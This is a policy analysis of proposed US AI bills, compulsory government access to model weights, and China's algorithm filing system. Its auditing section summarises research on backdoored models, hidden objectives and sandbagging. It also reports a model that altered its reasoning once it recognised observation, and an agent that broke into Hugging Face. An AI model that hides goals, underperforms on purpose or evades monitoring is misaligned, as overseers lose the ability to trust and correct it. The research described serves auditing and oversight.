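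The FRONTIER Act relies mainly on audits, published safety frameworks and incident reports. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the bill's strongest power is an emergency order, with which the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill defines catastrophe by the same casualty and dollar-damage figures as Anthropic's draft. Suspending development would stop a training run already under way, although nobody would need permission to start one.

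These details come from the July version, which Trahan has since been revising. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that the new version adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

The AI Kill Switch Act, written by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could then order a slowdown or a shutdown, with fines of up to $20 million a day for companies that disobey. This power is very different from a licence because it follows an incident.

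The bill's coverage is also narrow. Besides meeting the $100 million training cost threshold, an operator offering a system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, which a newly released system could hardly have earned. The sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill would probably not have applied to the breach that prompted it, because the breach began in an internal test of an unreleased model, and the bill excludes structured testing and covers only systems offered to others.

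Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act, so far a framework and not a bill, would license AI companies rather than individual training runs. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that AI companies valued at $1 billion or more could operate only with the consent of Congress, while a new federal authority would issue charters to the rest. High-risk systems would also need approval before release. Jayapal based the proposal on the oversight of national banks.

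The six tests give these results:

| Test | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act | Charter framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a company refuse without penalty? | No | No | No | No | No |
| Does the power apply before training? | No, before release | Partly, through limits on growth and inputs | Not to start a run, but orders can suspend one | No, after an incident | Yes, over the company |
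| Does the state keep weights or direct chips? | No sign of it | Could cap computing | No | No | Decides who may own infrastructure |
| Are the criteria published and equal? | Unclear | Government standards, but limits could differ by company | Yes | Yes for coverage, unclear for orders | "AI company" undefined |
| Can a court review decisions? | Unclear | Sponsors promise due process | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
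| Does the power expire? | Unclear | Unclear | Orders do, the power doesn't | Unclear | Charters need renewal every 10 years |

The FRONTIER Act does best, mainly because its emergency powers have many limits. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for an order and state the conditions for lifting it. The developer could ask for a hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to federal court in Washington. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, renewable only on a new finding.

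Even so, the two together could last 135 days, which is longer than the example training run. The limits could also be easy to avoid. The bill would make its procedure the only way for federal officials to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, but Lutnick gave no reason for the restrictions in his June letter to Anthropic. Officials who cited export controls could argue that the clause didn't apply to them.

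The SAFE AI Act comes closest to a training licence. A limit on inputs would let officials decide how large a run could be, and if CAISI set different limits for different companies, it would be deciding which of them could take the lead. Two things count against reading the bill as an attempt at capture. First, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes a targeted emergency power for "serious and immediate danger" and lets states adopt stronger protections, which would leave some authority outside Washington. Second, two of the three sponsors are Democrats who would be giving the power to a Republican administration, which people trying to take control of a technology don't usually do. This second point is weakened by an 18-month delay from early 2027, which would leave that administration only a few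 months to use most of the bill.

The charter framework has the widest reach, since losing a charter would end a company's AI business. Companies could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both, so a developer such as Google would have to give up either its models or the data centres that train them. Jayapal aims to keep chip and cloud companies from controlling the models that depend on them, but the law would still have a large effect on compute because it would dictate who could hold it. The ten-year charters and published list of conditions resemble ordinary regulation, but requiring Congress to vote on each large company departs from it, because legislators can refuse for any reason.

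All of these remain proposals, and any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse. Lau and colleagues put the incoming Democratic majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. An observer should therefore watch which clauses, especially SAFE's limits on inputs, survive when sponsors reintroduce their bills. Licensing could also come by other routes. For example, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, calls for an official plan that would recommend licensing requirements, among other things.

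### Is compute the right thing to license?

Critics object that compute is a poor proxy for what a model can do. Better algorithms weaken the link, as the arithmetic showed. Distillation also weakens it, because a developer can train a small model on a large model's answers and get much of the large model's ability with far less compute. A compute threshold can also cover a huge model that is harmless.

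Defenders reply that compute is only used to decide which developers to look at. It is the one figure that a developer knows before a run starts, and it is easy to check. Tests of dangerous abilities give better evidence, but they need a model to test. This is a good defence of notification, where a mistake means some paperwork for the developer, but a weaker defence of licensing, where the same mistake can delay a run by months.

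Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that companies would agree not to cross these limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. Perplexity is calculated from the probabilities that a model gives to the tokens that actually come next:

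perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

Here p is the probability given to each correct token. A model that always gives the right token a probability of 1 in 8 has a perplexity of 8, and one that gives it 1 in 4 has a perplexity of 4, so lower is better. Unlike FLOP, perplexity automatically reflects better algorithms. But a developer can measure it only once training has begun, so officials could use it to decide when to stop a run but not whether to allow one. The result also depends on the test text, and a model trained on that text will score too well. Pachocki did not say what the first limit should be.

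Another objection is that licences protect the companies that already lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argues that regulation for labs with "armies of lawyers" lets those labs write the rules and shut others out. Le Pogam was attacking the proposals of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who has a conflict of interest because Anthropic would be among the incumbents.

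Licensing delays may matter more than the paperwork. The thresholds keep the paperwork away from small companies, since 10²⁶ FLOP would have cost about $500 million at 2023 prices, and any company that can pay that can pay lawyers. Amodei has delayed Anthropic's next training run by at least six weeks and calls that "very substantial" in a race where the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A licensing office that took 90 days over one application and 30 over another could change which lab was ahead without refusing either. Fixed deadlines, published decision times and automatic approval when the office misses a deadline would reduce this danger. If a draft rule lacked them, that would be a better sign of capture than its threshold.

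A rule that requires a risk assessment before training is a licence if an agency has to accept the assessment before the run can start, and a notification rule if the company can file it and carry on. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) lists Amodei's proposals, which include a compulsory risk assessment before companies train advanced models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to build its successor. The waiting period falls between notification and licensing because it ends automatically unless, as Freedom Bunker reports, a qualified agency extends it.

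Le Pogam also complains that Amodei says much about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. Anthropic's draft bill addresses this by requiring the Commerce Department to persuade a federal judge before halting a model. Under a licence, the company has to persuade the official instead. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the incidents the leading labs have disclosed caused the billion dollars of damage or the widespread deaths that the draft targets. Officials using the bill's procedure might therefore act too late, which is the main argument for requiring companies to get permission before training.

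Some opponents argue that slowing American developers at all would let China win. Lifland and colleagues reply that it would slow Chinese developers too, because they distil American models and could steal American algorithms and weights. That is plausible while China is behind, but the argument weakens as Chinese developers approach the lead.

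## How would compulsory government access to model weights be recognised?

The strongest sign of state control would be a law requiring companies to give officials a copy of the weights that they can run. The state could then use the model itself, whereas a licensing office can only stop a company from training or selling it. Such a law is easy to confuse with milder duties, because politicians and reporters use the word "access" for anything from a chat account to a full copy of the weights.

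### Four kinds of access

| Access | What officials can learn | What officials can do | Who can cut it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the released product | How it treats the public | Use it as a customer would | The company |
| Queries to a version with reduced safeguards | What the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards | Use abilities the public can't, while the company watches | The company |
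| Inspection of weights on company premises | Much about how the model produces its answers | Run their own analyses, but take no weights away | The company |
| A copy held by the state | The same, with no time limit | Run, alter and share the model | Only the state |

With an account for the released product, officials type in questions and read the answers. A refusal doesn't tell them whether the model is unable to help build a weapon or has only had training not to. Queries also reveal little about rare failures. If p is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer, the chance that n independent requests produce none is:

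(1 − p)ⁿ

For 1,000 requests, this chance falls to 5 per cent when p is about 0.3 per cent. Testers who see 1,000 refusals in a row therefore can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 0.3 per cent, which would mean about 3,000 harmful answers a day from a service that gets a million such requests a day. The calculation covers only the kinds of request the testers thought of.

Developers usually train a model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters that catch some of what gets through. If a company gives officials a version without these safeguards, the officials can measure what the model could do for someone who bypassed them, and they gain a tool that the public doesn't have. But every question still goes to the company's computers, where staff can log it or close the account. The company can also let testers train the model further through the same connection without showing them any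 weights.

Inspectors on the company's premises can run their own programs on the weights and leave with the results but not the weights. They can record activations, which are the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, and calculate gradients, which show how a small change to an input or a weight would alter the answer. They can also take a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from all the weights, to check later that the company released the model they tested.

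With a copy of the weights, officials no longer need the company's computers, only chips and the software that runs the model. A trillion weights stored at two bytes each take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 25 of them could hold the weights, and 32 would leave some room for the model's working data. The officials could then remove the safeguards, retrain the model for hacking, share it with other agencies or keep using it after the company withdrew it. Under the other arrangements, the company can refuse any of this or switch the model off.

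A state that stores an encrypted copy of the weights can't run the model if the company keeps the key. But a state doesn't need a copy to use the model if it can order the company to run it on the state's behalf.

A copy of a model's weights also loses value as newer models appear. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed American ones by just over four months. A single transfer would therefore put a state only a few months ahead of the public. A standing right to the weights of every new model would be a much stronger sign that the state is taking control.

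### The Senate bill that names weights

The clearest American proposal is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy within 90 days of enactment. The programme would cover systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the Secretary of Energy could change that definition only if Congress approved the change by joint resolution.

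The bill sets no revenue or spending threshold. It covers anyone who designs, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for commercial use, so it could apply to a start-up that retrains a very large model it has downloaded. It also covers anyone who takes steps to start a training run of that size.

Developers would have to take part in the programme and give the Secretary, on request, whatever the programme needed. This may include the system's code, training data and weights, details of its training and design, and the "interface engine or other implementation", which appears to mean the software that runs the model. Apart from chips, that is nearly everything the Energy Department would need to run the model without the company. The department already has powerful computers at the national laboratories it operates, including the ones that design nuclear weapons.

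A developer that didn't comply could not deploy its system. Deployment means giving access to anyone outside the company, so a company could use a model internally. It would still have to supply the materials, because the fine applies to refusing to do so as well as to an unlawful release. The fine is at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The minimum is about a fifth of the $4.8 million a day it would cost to rent the 100,000 chips in the licensing example, so the effect on a frontier developer would depend on how far above the minimum a court went.

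The ban on deployment resembles a release licence, but a developer that handed over everything could release a model even if it did badly in the tests. However, the bill doesn't define "participate". If the department decided that a developer had not participated until the tests were over, and took a year to finish them, the ban would work as a release licence without a deadline.

The bill would require the programme to develop proposals for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seemed likely to arise. Such a requirement is unusual in a bill about safety testing. The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The clause does not give officials the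 power to nationalize anything, and Congress would need to pass another law to do so.

The bill has no rules about where the department must keep the weights, who may see them, when it must return or delete them, or whether it may use them for anything except testing. It limits requests to what is necessary for the programme, but the programme's tasks include judging whether AI could escape human control and planning what to do about it, so officials could justify asking for almost anything. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose a company's secrets without authority, but it wouldn't stop the department from using a company's model for its own purposes.

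In the invented example, a demand for weights with no limits on their use was ten times as likely under capture as under ordinary regulation. S. 2938 should get a lower ratio, because it would send the weights to a testing programme that ends after seven years unless Congress renews it. The bill is also only a proposal from two senators, neither of whom speaks for the administration. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as proposed in February 2026. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

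Two other American proposals could put weights in government hands without mentioning them. Broadband Breakfast reports that Jayapal's charter framework would require high-risk systems to be shown to be safe in isolated government testing facilities. Running a model in an isolated facility requires installing its weights there. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes further. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, a new federal department would inspect powerful models before release, and companies could forfeit intellectual property connected with violations. Forfeiture could make the state the owner of a model, though the bill's sponsors want to stop superintelligence, not to acquire it.

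The SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills lean towards access without custody, since they rely on evaluators inside the companies or on independent organizations.

### What governments receive now

The US government tests frontier models under voluntary agreements between developers and CAISI. CAISI announced the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. The agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI followed on 5 May 2026.

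*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*, an announcement by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the fullest public account of the testing. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Officials from other agencies may join the tests, and a task force called TRAINS gathers their feedback. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the task force's members as the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the National Security Agency and the National Institutes of Health. Some of these agencies would have their own uses for a model that is good at hacking, so it is more important to know whether they see only test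 results.

NIST did not disclose whether weights ever leave the companies. The agreements support testing in classified environments, which makes this harder to determine. Classified networks are separate from the internet, so officials can't send secret test questions to a company's ordinary servers. Someone has to install the model on the classified side. The company can still withdraw the model if it or its cloud contractor installs it and controls the machines, but if a government agency controls them, the state in effect has a copy. Such testing dates back to at least 2024, when the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear arsenal, tested Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment to see whether it would reveal sensitive nuclear information.

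Outsiders have little information about the US government's agreements with AI companies. Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department's page about its new agreements was gone six days after they were announced in May. The Defense Department also has classified agreements with Google and OpenAI. MediaPost's *Google, Microsoft, xAI To Send Models To U.S. Government For Security Review* notes that their full text is not public, though OpenAI published its own account in March 2026. The missing Commerce Department page is weak evidence of compulsory access, since a department might remove a page because of a dispute over wording.

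The UK's AI Security Institute also relies on agreements. The government launched it in November 2023, as the AI Safety Institute, without any legal power to demand a model. In September 2023, the Financial Times had reported that British officials were negotiating with OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic to examine their models' inner workings. Anthropic raised security concerns about transferring weights and said it was exploring access through an interface.

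Later testing involved deeper access but no known transfer of weights. In September 2025 OpenAI described giving the British testers access to versions of its models without safeguards, unpublished details of how its protections worked, and the written reasoning of a system that monitors for biological misuse. The testers were attacking protections that OpenAI runs as part of its service, so they needed access to its systems but not a copy of the weights.

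Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model either to investigate systemic risks or to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and request access through an interface or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Its request must state the legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline. A company can't lawfully refuse, and can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover if it does.

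Article 92 doesn't mention weights. The Commission could argue that "further appropriate technical means" covers them, and a company could reply that the drafters would have named weights if they had meant to include them. The drafters did so elsewhere in the Act, where an independent body that certifies some high-risk systems can get access to the trained model and its "relevant parameters", but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

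| Arrangement | Can a company lawfully refuse? | What the testers receive | Do weights leave the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | Yes | Models before and after release, often with reduced safeguards | Not disclosed |
| UK AI Security Institute | Yes | Models before release, versions without safeguards, details of protections | No known case |
| European Commission | No | Access through an interface or other technical means, including source code | Unclear in the Act |
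| S. 2938 (proposed) | No | Code, training data, weights and running software on request | Yes, if the department asks for them |

The EU has the strongest powers in force, yet its rules look more like ordinary regulation than the American proposal, S. 2938, does. Article 78 of the AI Act requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it for its original purpose. S. 2938 also limits requests to what is necessary, but it doesn't require authorities to protect or delete the data. The EU also has less to gain from a copy of the weights, since the Act doesn't cover military or national-security uses.

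### What an observer would see

The wording of a law or contract is the best evidence. A duty to make weights available for inspection leaves them with the company, while a duty to "provide" them, as in S. 2938, lets officials ask for a copy. A testing law should also limit officials to testing and set a date for deleting the weights. A phrase such as "any lawful government purpose" would let them use the model for intelligence or war.

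Exemptions for the state deserve the same attention. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House bill, counts theft of a model's weights or unauthorized access to them as a critical safety incident, but its definition of catastrophic risk excludes risks from "lawful activity of the Federal Government". This exemption gives officials no access to weights, and it may be meant to spare companies from reporting on their military customers. If a law did give officials access, the same exemption would remove the government's own use of a model from the scrutiny applied to everyone else.

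The Pentagon normally buys commercial software on the seller's usual licence terms. When it helps pay for developing software, it can instead get "government purpose rights", which let it use, change and share the software within the government and with its contractors. If contracts for frontier models moved from commercial licences to government purpose rights, the state would be gaining control through its spending, without Congress first having to pass a law over companies' objections.

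A state that expects to hold weights would also need custody rules that set who keeps the encryption keys, how many people must approve each use, and who reads the log. Such rules are an ambiguous sign on their own, because a careful regulator and an intelligence agency would both write them. Control of the keys is more revealing, because the company still has a veto if each decryption requires its approval.

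A government facility for testing a model would be hard to spot. Thirty-two H100s fit in four servers that together draw about 41 kilowatts, roughly the average use of 34 American homes, so the facility would not show up in satellite images. Budget requests and contract notices are more likely to reveal it, unless the money is in a classified budget. Testing one model takes a few dozen chips, so an agency that buys tens of thousands probably wants to use models on a large scale.

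Clearance requirements are easier to see, because job advertisements often mention them, but less informative. Any company that sells to the Pentagon's classified programmes, whether or not it develops AI, needs a facility clearance, and its senior managers need personal clearances. A stronger sign would be a state requiring clearance for everyone who works on frontier models, including those made only for the public, because officials would then decide who could work on them.

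Stock market listings could help outsiders detect compulsory access. Anthropic has been preparing to go public, and listed American companies must tell investors about material risks, which would probably include being forced to hand over the model weights that are their most valuable asset. But companies may leave classified information out of these filings, so the lack of a disclosure would be weak evidence that no transfer had happened.

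### Do auditors need the weights?

The best argument for access to weights comes from people who want outside checks on the companies. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send queries may miss failures and draw misleading conclusions. With the weights, auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that defeat the safeguards, which is much faster than guessing. They can also study a model's internal workings and retrain it to bring out abilities it doesn't normally show. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

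Guessing prompts can fail to reveal a hidden trigger. Suppose someone has trained a model to behave differently whenever a prompt contains a secret password of eight lower-case letters. There are 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible passwords, and a tester trying 1,000 a second would need more than six years to get through them all. Davidson and colleagues fear this kind of hidden loyalty, which no realistic number of ordinary queries would rule out.

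Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of deeper access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit known flaws in the automated scoring that developers use in training, and to hide this. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. The three teams with the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only send queries, failed. The result supports Casper and colleagues, but it comes from only four teams and one model. The training data also helped the successful teams a lot, so the result doesn't show how well they would have done with the weights alone.

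Access to weights also helps testers find knowledge that a developer has tried to remove from a model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che et al., 2025) found that 16 or fewer steps of further training could undo leading removal methods. A tester who could only send queries to such a model might conclude that it knew nothing about, say, making pathogens, although someone who stole the weights could recover the knowledge with little further training.

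Tests based on a model's answers are less reliable for newer models. Tom's Hardware reports that in OpenAI's own computer-use safety test, the share of misaligned outcomes fell from 18.8 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4 per cent with GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI also found that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor, because the model began to recognize that it was being observed and adjusted its explanations. A lower score is less reassuring if the model can tell it is being tested. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told AP that more powerful models are harder to oversee.

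Access to weights doesn't fully solve this problem. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that someone can hide a trigger that no efficient query-based test will find. For one simple kind of model, they showed that even an auditor with the full weights and training data could not find it. Nobody has shown the same for large language models, but the proof undermines any claim that inspecting weights could certify a model as free of hidden loyalties.

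A government could also get some of the benefit of weight access without having the weights. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor and colleagues had one team train several models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team try to identify which ones did. The second team could not do so reliably, even with tools that read the models' activations. The best method was to train each model a little further on one correct demonstration of the task. This brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that were not underperforming on purpose. A company could offer this kind of training through an interface.

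Auditing is therefore a strong reason to give auditors deep access to a model, but a much weaker reason for the state to hold a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues say that auditors could run analyses remotely without seeing the weights, or work at a secure site, with legal duties of confidentiality. Common Dreams reports that Amodei's proposals of November 2026 similarly include independent evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access", and according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), Anthropic already works with such evaluators. "Employee-like access" is vague, since most employees of a well-run AI company shouldn't be able to copy its weights, and some may not be able to run analyses on them either.

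The best reason for a government to want its own copy of the weights is that inspectors on company premises depend on the company. The company could show them a different model from the one it uses, record their test questions and train on them, or delay their work until after the release. Inspectors are even more dependent when access is voluntary. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion piece in favour of licensed private auditors, describes leading independent testers such as METR and Apollo Research as surviving on whatever access they can negotiate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and its allies told Senate leaders in September that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow".

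A law could deal with most of this without giving the state a copy of the weights. It could make access compulsory, set deadlines, and let inspectors bring their own computers on site. Inspectors could compare fingerprints to check that the company deploys the model they tested, though they would have to take one on the machines that serve customers. Secret test questions are harder to protect this way, but inspectors could run them on a sealed machine that the company's staff can't read, then wipe it while both sides watch. If a government rejected all of these options and insisted on keeping the weights, an observer would have good reason to suspect another purpose.

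### Theft and misuse

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a RAND report by Nevo and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal a developer's weights. InfoCom reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to protect its weights better, though Amodei denied that a security incident was the reason.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has a 5 per cent chance each year of losing a model to thieves. If the state keeps a second copy with the same risk, and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one copy leaks is:

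1 − (0.95 × 0.95) ≈ 9.8 per cent

Even if the state's site had a risk of only 1 per cent, the total risk would rise to about 6 per cent. A second copy never lowers the risk. The security argument for custody is that moving the only copy to a better-protected government site could lower it. But a company that serves millions of users needs its weights in many data centres, so the argument works better for a model that the company doesn't plan to release.

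Governments have also lost dangerous software. In 2016 and 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry ransomware used one of them to lock computers around the world, including in British hospitals. The agency could only partly fix that mistake, by helping Microsoft patch the flaw that the tool exploited. No one can patch stolen weights, because the thief can run them on a separate computer.

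Misuse by the state is harder to detect than theft. When officials query a model on a company's servers, the company has a record and its staff may object. With its own copy, an agency could remove the model's refusals and use it to search citizens' messages or write malware, and nobody outside the agency would have a log. Secrecy rules could prevent even the legislature from finding out. A law that let the state hold weights could reduce this danger by giving a court or a congressional committee its own record of every use, which the agency could not edit, but S. 2938 has no such provision.

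## What does algorithm registration show?

A company that registers an algorithm with the state usually fills in a form and keeps its weights and chips. China has the most developed registration system. In 2022 companies there filed their algorithms after launch. By late 2023 officials were testing chatbots before public release, although the wording of the rules had hardly changed. Whether a register is a sign of state control therefore depends on how officials use it.

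### China's three sets of rules

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, led the writing of all three sets of rules. The first has applied since March 2022 to recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos or products that a user sees. A provider must file within 10 working days of launch if its service has "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", meaning roughly that it could sway opinion or bring people together to act. In *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, the pseudonymous researcher Bit Wise infers that the drafters intended a simple register, since the service is already running when the provider files.

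The second set, from late 2022, covers "deep synthesis", meaning software that generates or alters text, images, sound and video. It extends the duty to register beyond companies that offer a service to include those that supply the technology behind it. Baidu has therefore filed its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for the version it sells to businesses.

The third set, the Interim Measures on generative AI, took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing under the 2022 procedure. Read literally, this would still allow a company to launch before filing. In practice, the CAC set up a separate filing for large language models, which companies complete before launch. A Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that "practice started first" and that formal law-making might follow.

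A chatbot now normally needs both filings, which Yin, Deng and colleagues (*Cybersecurity 2026*) call a "dual filing" requirement. They note that products with no generative features need only the older filing.

The Interim Measures apply only to models offered to the public in China, and they have no compute threshold. Even a small company needs approval for a modest public chatbot, but a company can train a model of any size for internal use without filing anything.

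### Following one filing

Guangzhou's industry bureau explains both procedures to local companies in its *Guide to Algorithm Filing and Large-Model Filing and Registration*. The algorithm filing is mostly paperwork. A company registers itself and, once officials accept its details, enters the algorithm. It attaches a signed undertaking, an account of how it manages algorithm security, a security self-assessment and a short text for the public.

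To file a large model, a company fills in a form from the provincial cyberspace office, describing how the model works, what data it was trained on and how the company moderates content. The company also submits its own security assessment, its user agreement and privacy policy, its data-labelling rules, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

The company must also create two kinds of test account, one with its content-review layer and one without. The second kind lets officials see the model's unfiltered output. CAISI, the American testing body, gets similar access when developers supply versions with reduced safeguards. In both cases the model can stay on the company's computers.

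National technical documents set out what the security assessment must cover. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated a 2024 version that names more than 30 risks. Some, such as bias and leaks of personal information, would be familiar to any regulator, but others concern answers about Chinese politics and history. That version requires a company to ask its model at least 1,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a separate sample it ought to answer. The second sample includes questions about China's political system, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics.

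The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it is not satisfied, the company corrects its documents or adjusts the model and resubmits. Once satisfied, the office passes the filing to the CAC in Beijing, which reviews everything again and issues a filing number. A company that fails the national review has to start again. The guide gives no deadline for either review.

Lawyers told Bit Wise that a company may have to retrain its model several times before the CAC is satisfied with how it behaves, and that some outside agencies carry out the tests. All the insiders Bit Wise spoke to expected the main concern to be political and other content. One lawyer said that a company can't really fail, because it can always change the model and try again. The wait can still hurt the company, though. In February 2026, GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced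 to 2 months* (2026) reported that two months was the new average in Beijing, where officials had begun to guide applicants one by one.

Companies that build a product on somebody else's filed model register with the local office and don't have to submit a security assessment report.

A product without a filing risks being removed from app stores. *Preliminary Analysis of Algorithm Filing and Security Assessment Requirements* (Xie and Zhao, 2023) reports that a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps connected with ChatGPT two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, and told their developers that they lacked the necessary permits. Live products must now display the name and filing number of the model they use, which makes missing filings easier to spot.

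Enforcement has broadened since then. According to ET Net's *First Stage of Mainland Campaign Deals With Over 14,000 AI Products* (2026), a CAC campaign that began in April 2026 made unfiled models one of its targets, and Huawei's app store began checking for filings. The 14,000 products also include some with weak filters or unlabelled AI-generated material, so it's unclear from this figure how many went offline because they lacked a filing.

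### What the regulator learns

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released the first 30 algorithm filings in August 2022. *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance* (Sheehan and Du, 2022) found that each public entry was usually a single page with short answers under six headings, so general that a reader learned almost nothing from them. The entry for the "hot search" list on Weibo, a social media platform, described an unsurprising formula that adds up how much people search for, discuss and share a topic, then multiplies the total by a measure of interaction.

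Sheehan and Du read the registry's user manual, whose screenshots showed parts of the form that the public never sees. Companies had to name every training data set and its source, declare whether the algorithm used biometric or other personal information, and upload the security self-assessment. The manual mentioned further sections on the algorithm's strategy and risks but did not show them. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the state was getting the algorithms or their code, contrary to what some commentators had assumed.

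Sheehan and Du also doubted that the regulator could make full use of the information it received. In one reported meeting, ByteDance staff used metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to CAC officials. They still expected the registry to matter, because officials who roughly understand which algorithms the industry uses know what to ask for next. They compared it to China's early internet controls, which outsiders mocked as clumsy but which the government gradually tightened until they worked.

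Neither filing appears to require weights. The Guangzhou list of materials mentions neither weights nor chips, although it is open-ended. Peking University's *Registration Form for On-Campus Large-Model Projects* (2026) has fields for the number and maker of the training chips, the ownership of any outside cloud provider and the location of its servers. The form is internal to the university, but it also has fields for the base model's filing number and a detailed breakdown of training data, so the university may be collecting what a later filing would need. If so, the regulator is gathering some information about compute for individual services.

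The lack of a demand for weights is only modest evidence of restraint. Article 19 of the Interim Measures requires providers to give inspectors "necessary" technical and data support, and officials could try to stretch that to cover weights. In many cases they wouldn't need to, because DeepSeek and several other leading Chinese developers publish the weights of their main models, which the state can download like anyone else.

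### How many filings there are

By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the national filing and 955 applications built on filed models had registered locally, according to the Cyberspace Administration's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026). In September and October, 133 services completed the filing and 224 applications registered.

The national list grew from 64 services in December 2023 to 302 a year later, as Cui (2025) reported in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives 748 for the end of 2025. Approvals averaged about 37 a month in 2025 and about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026.

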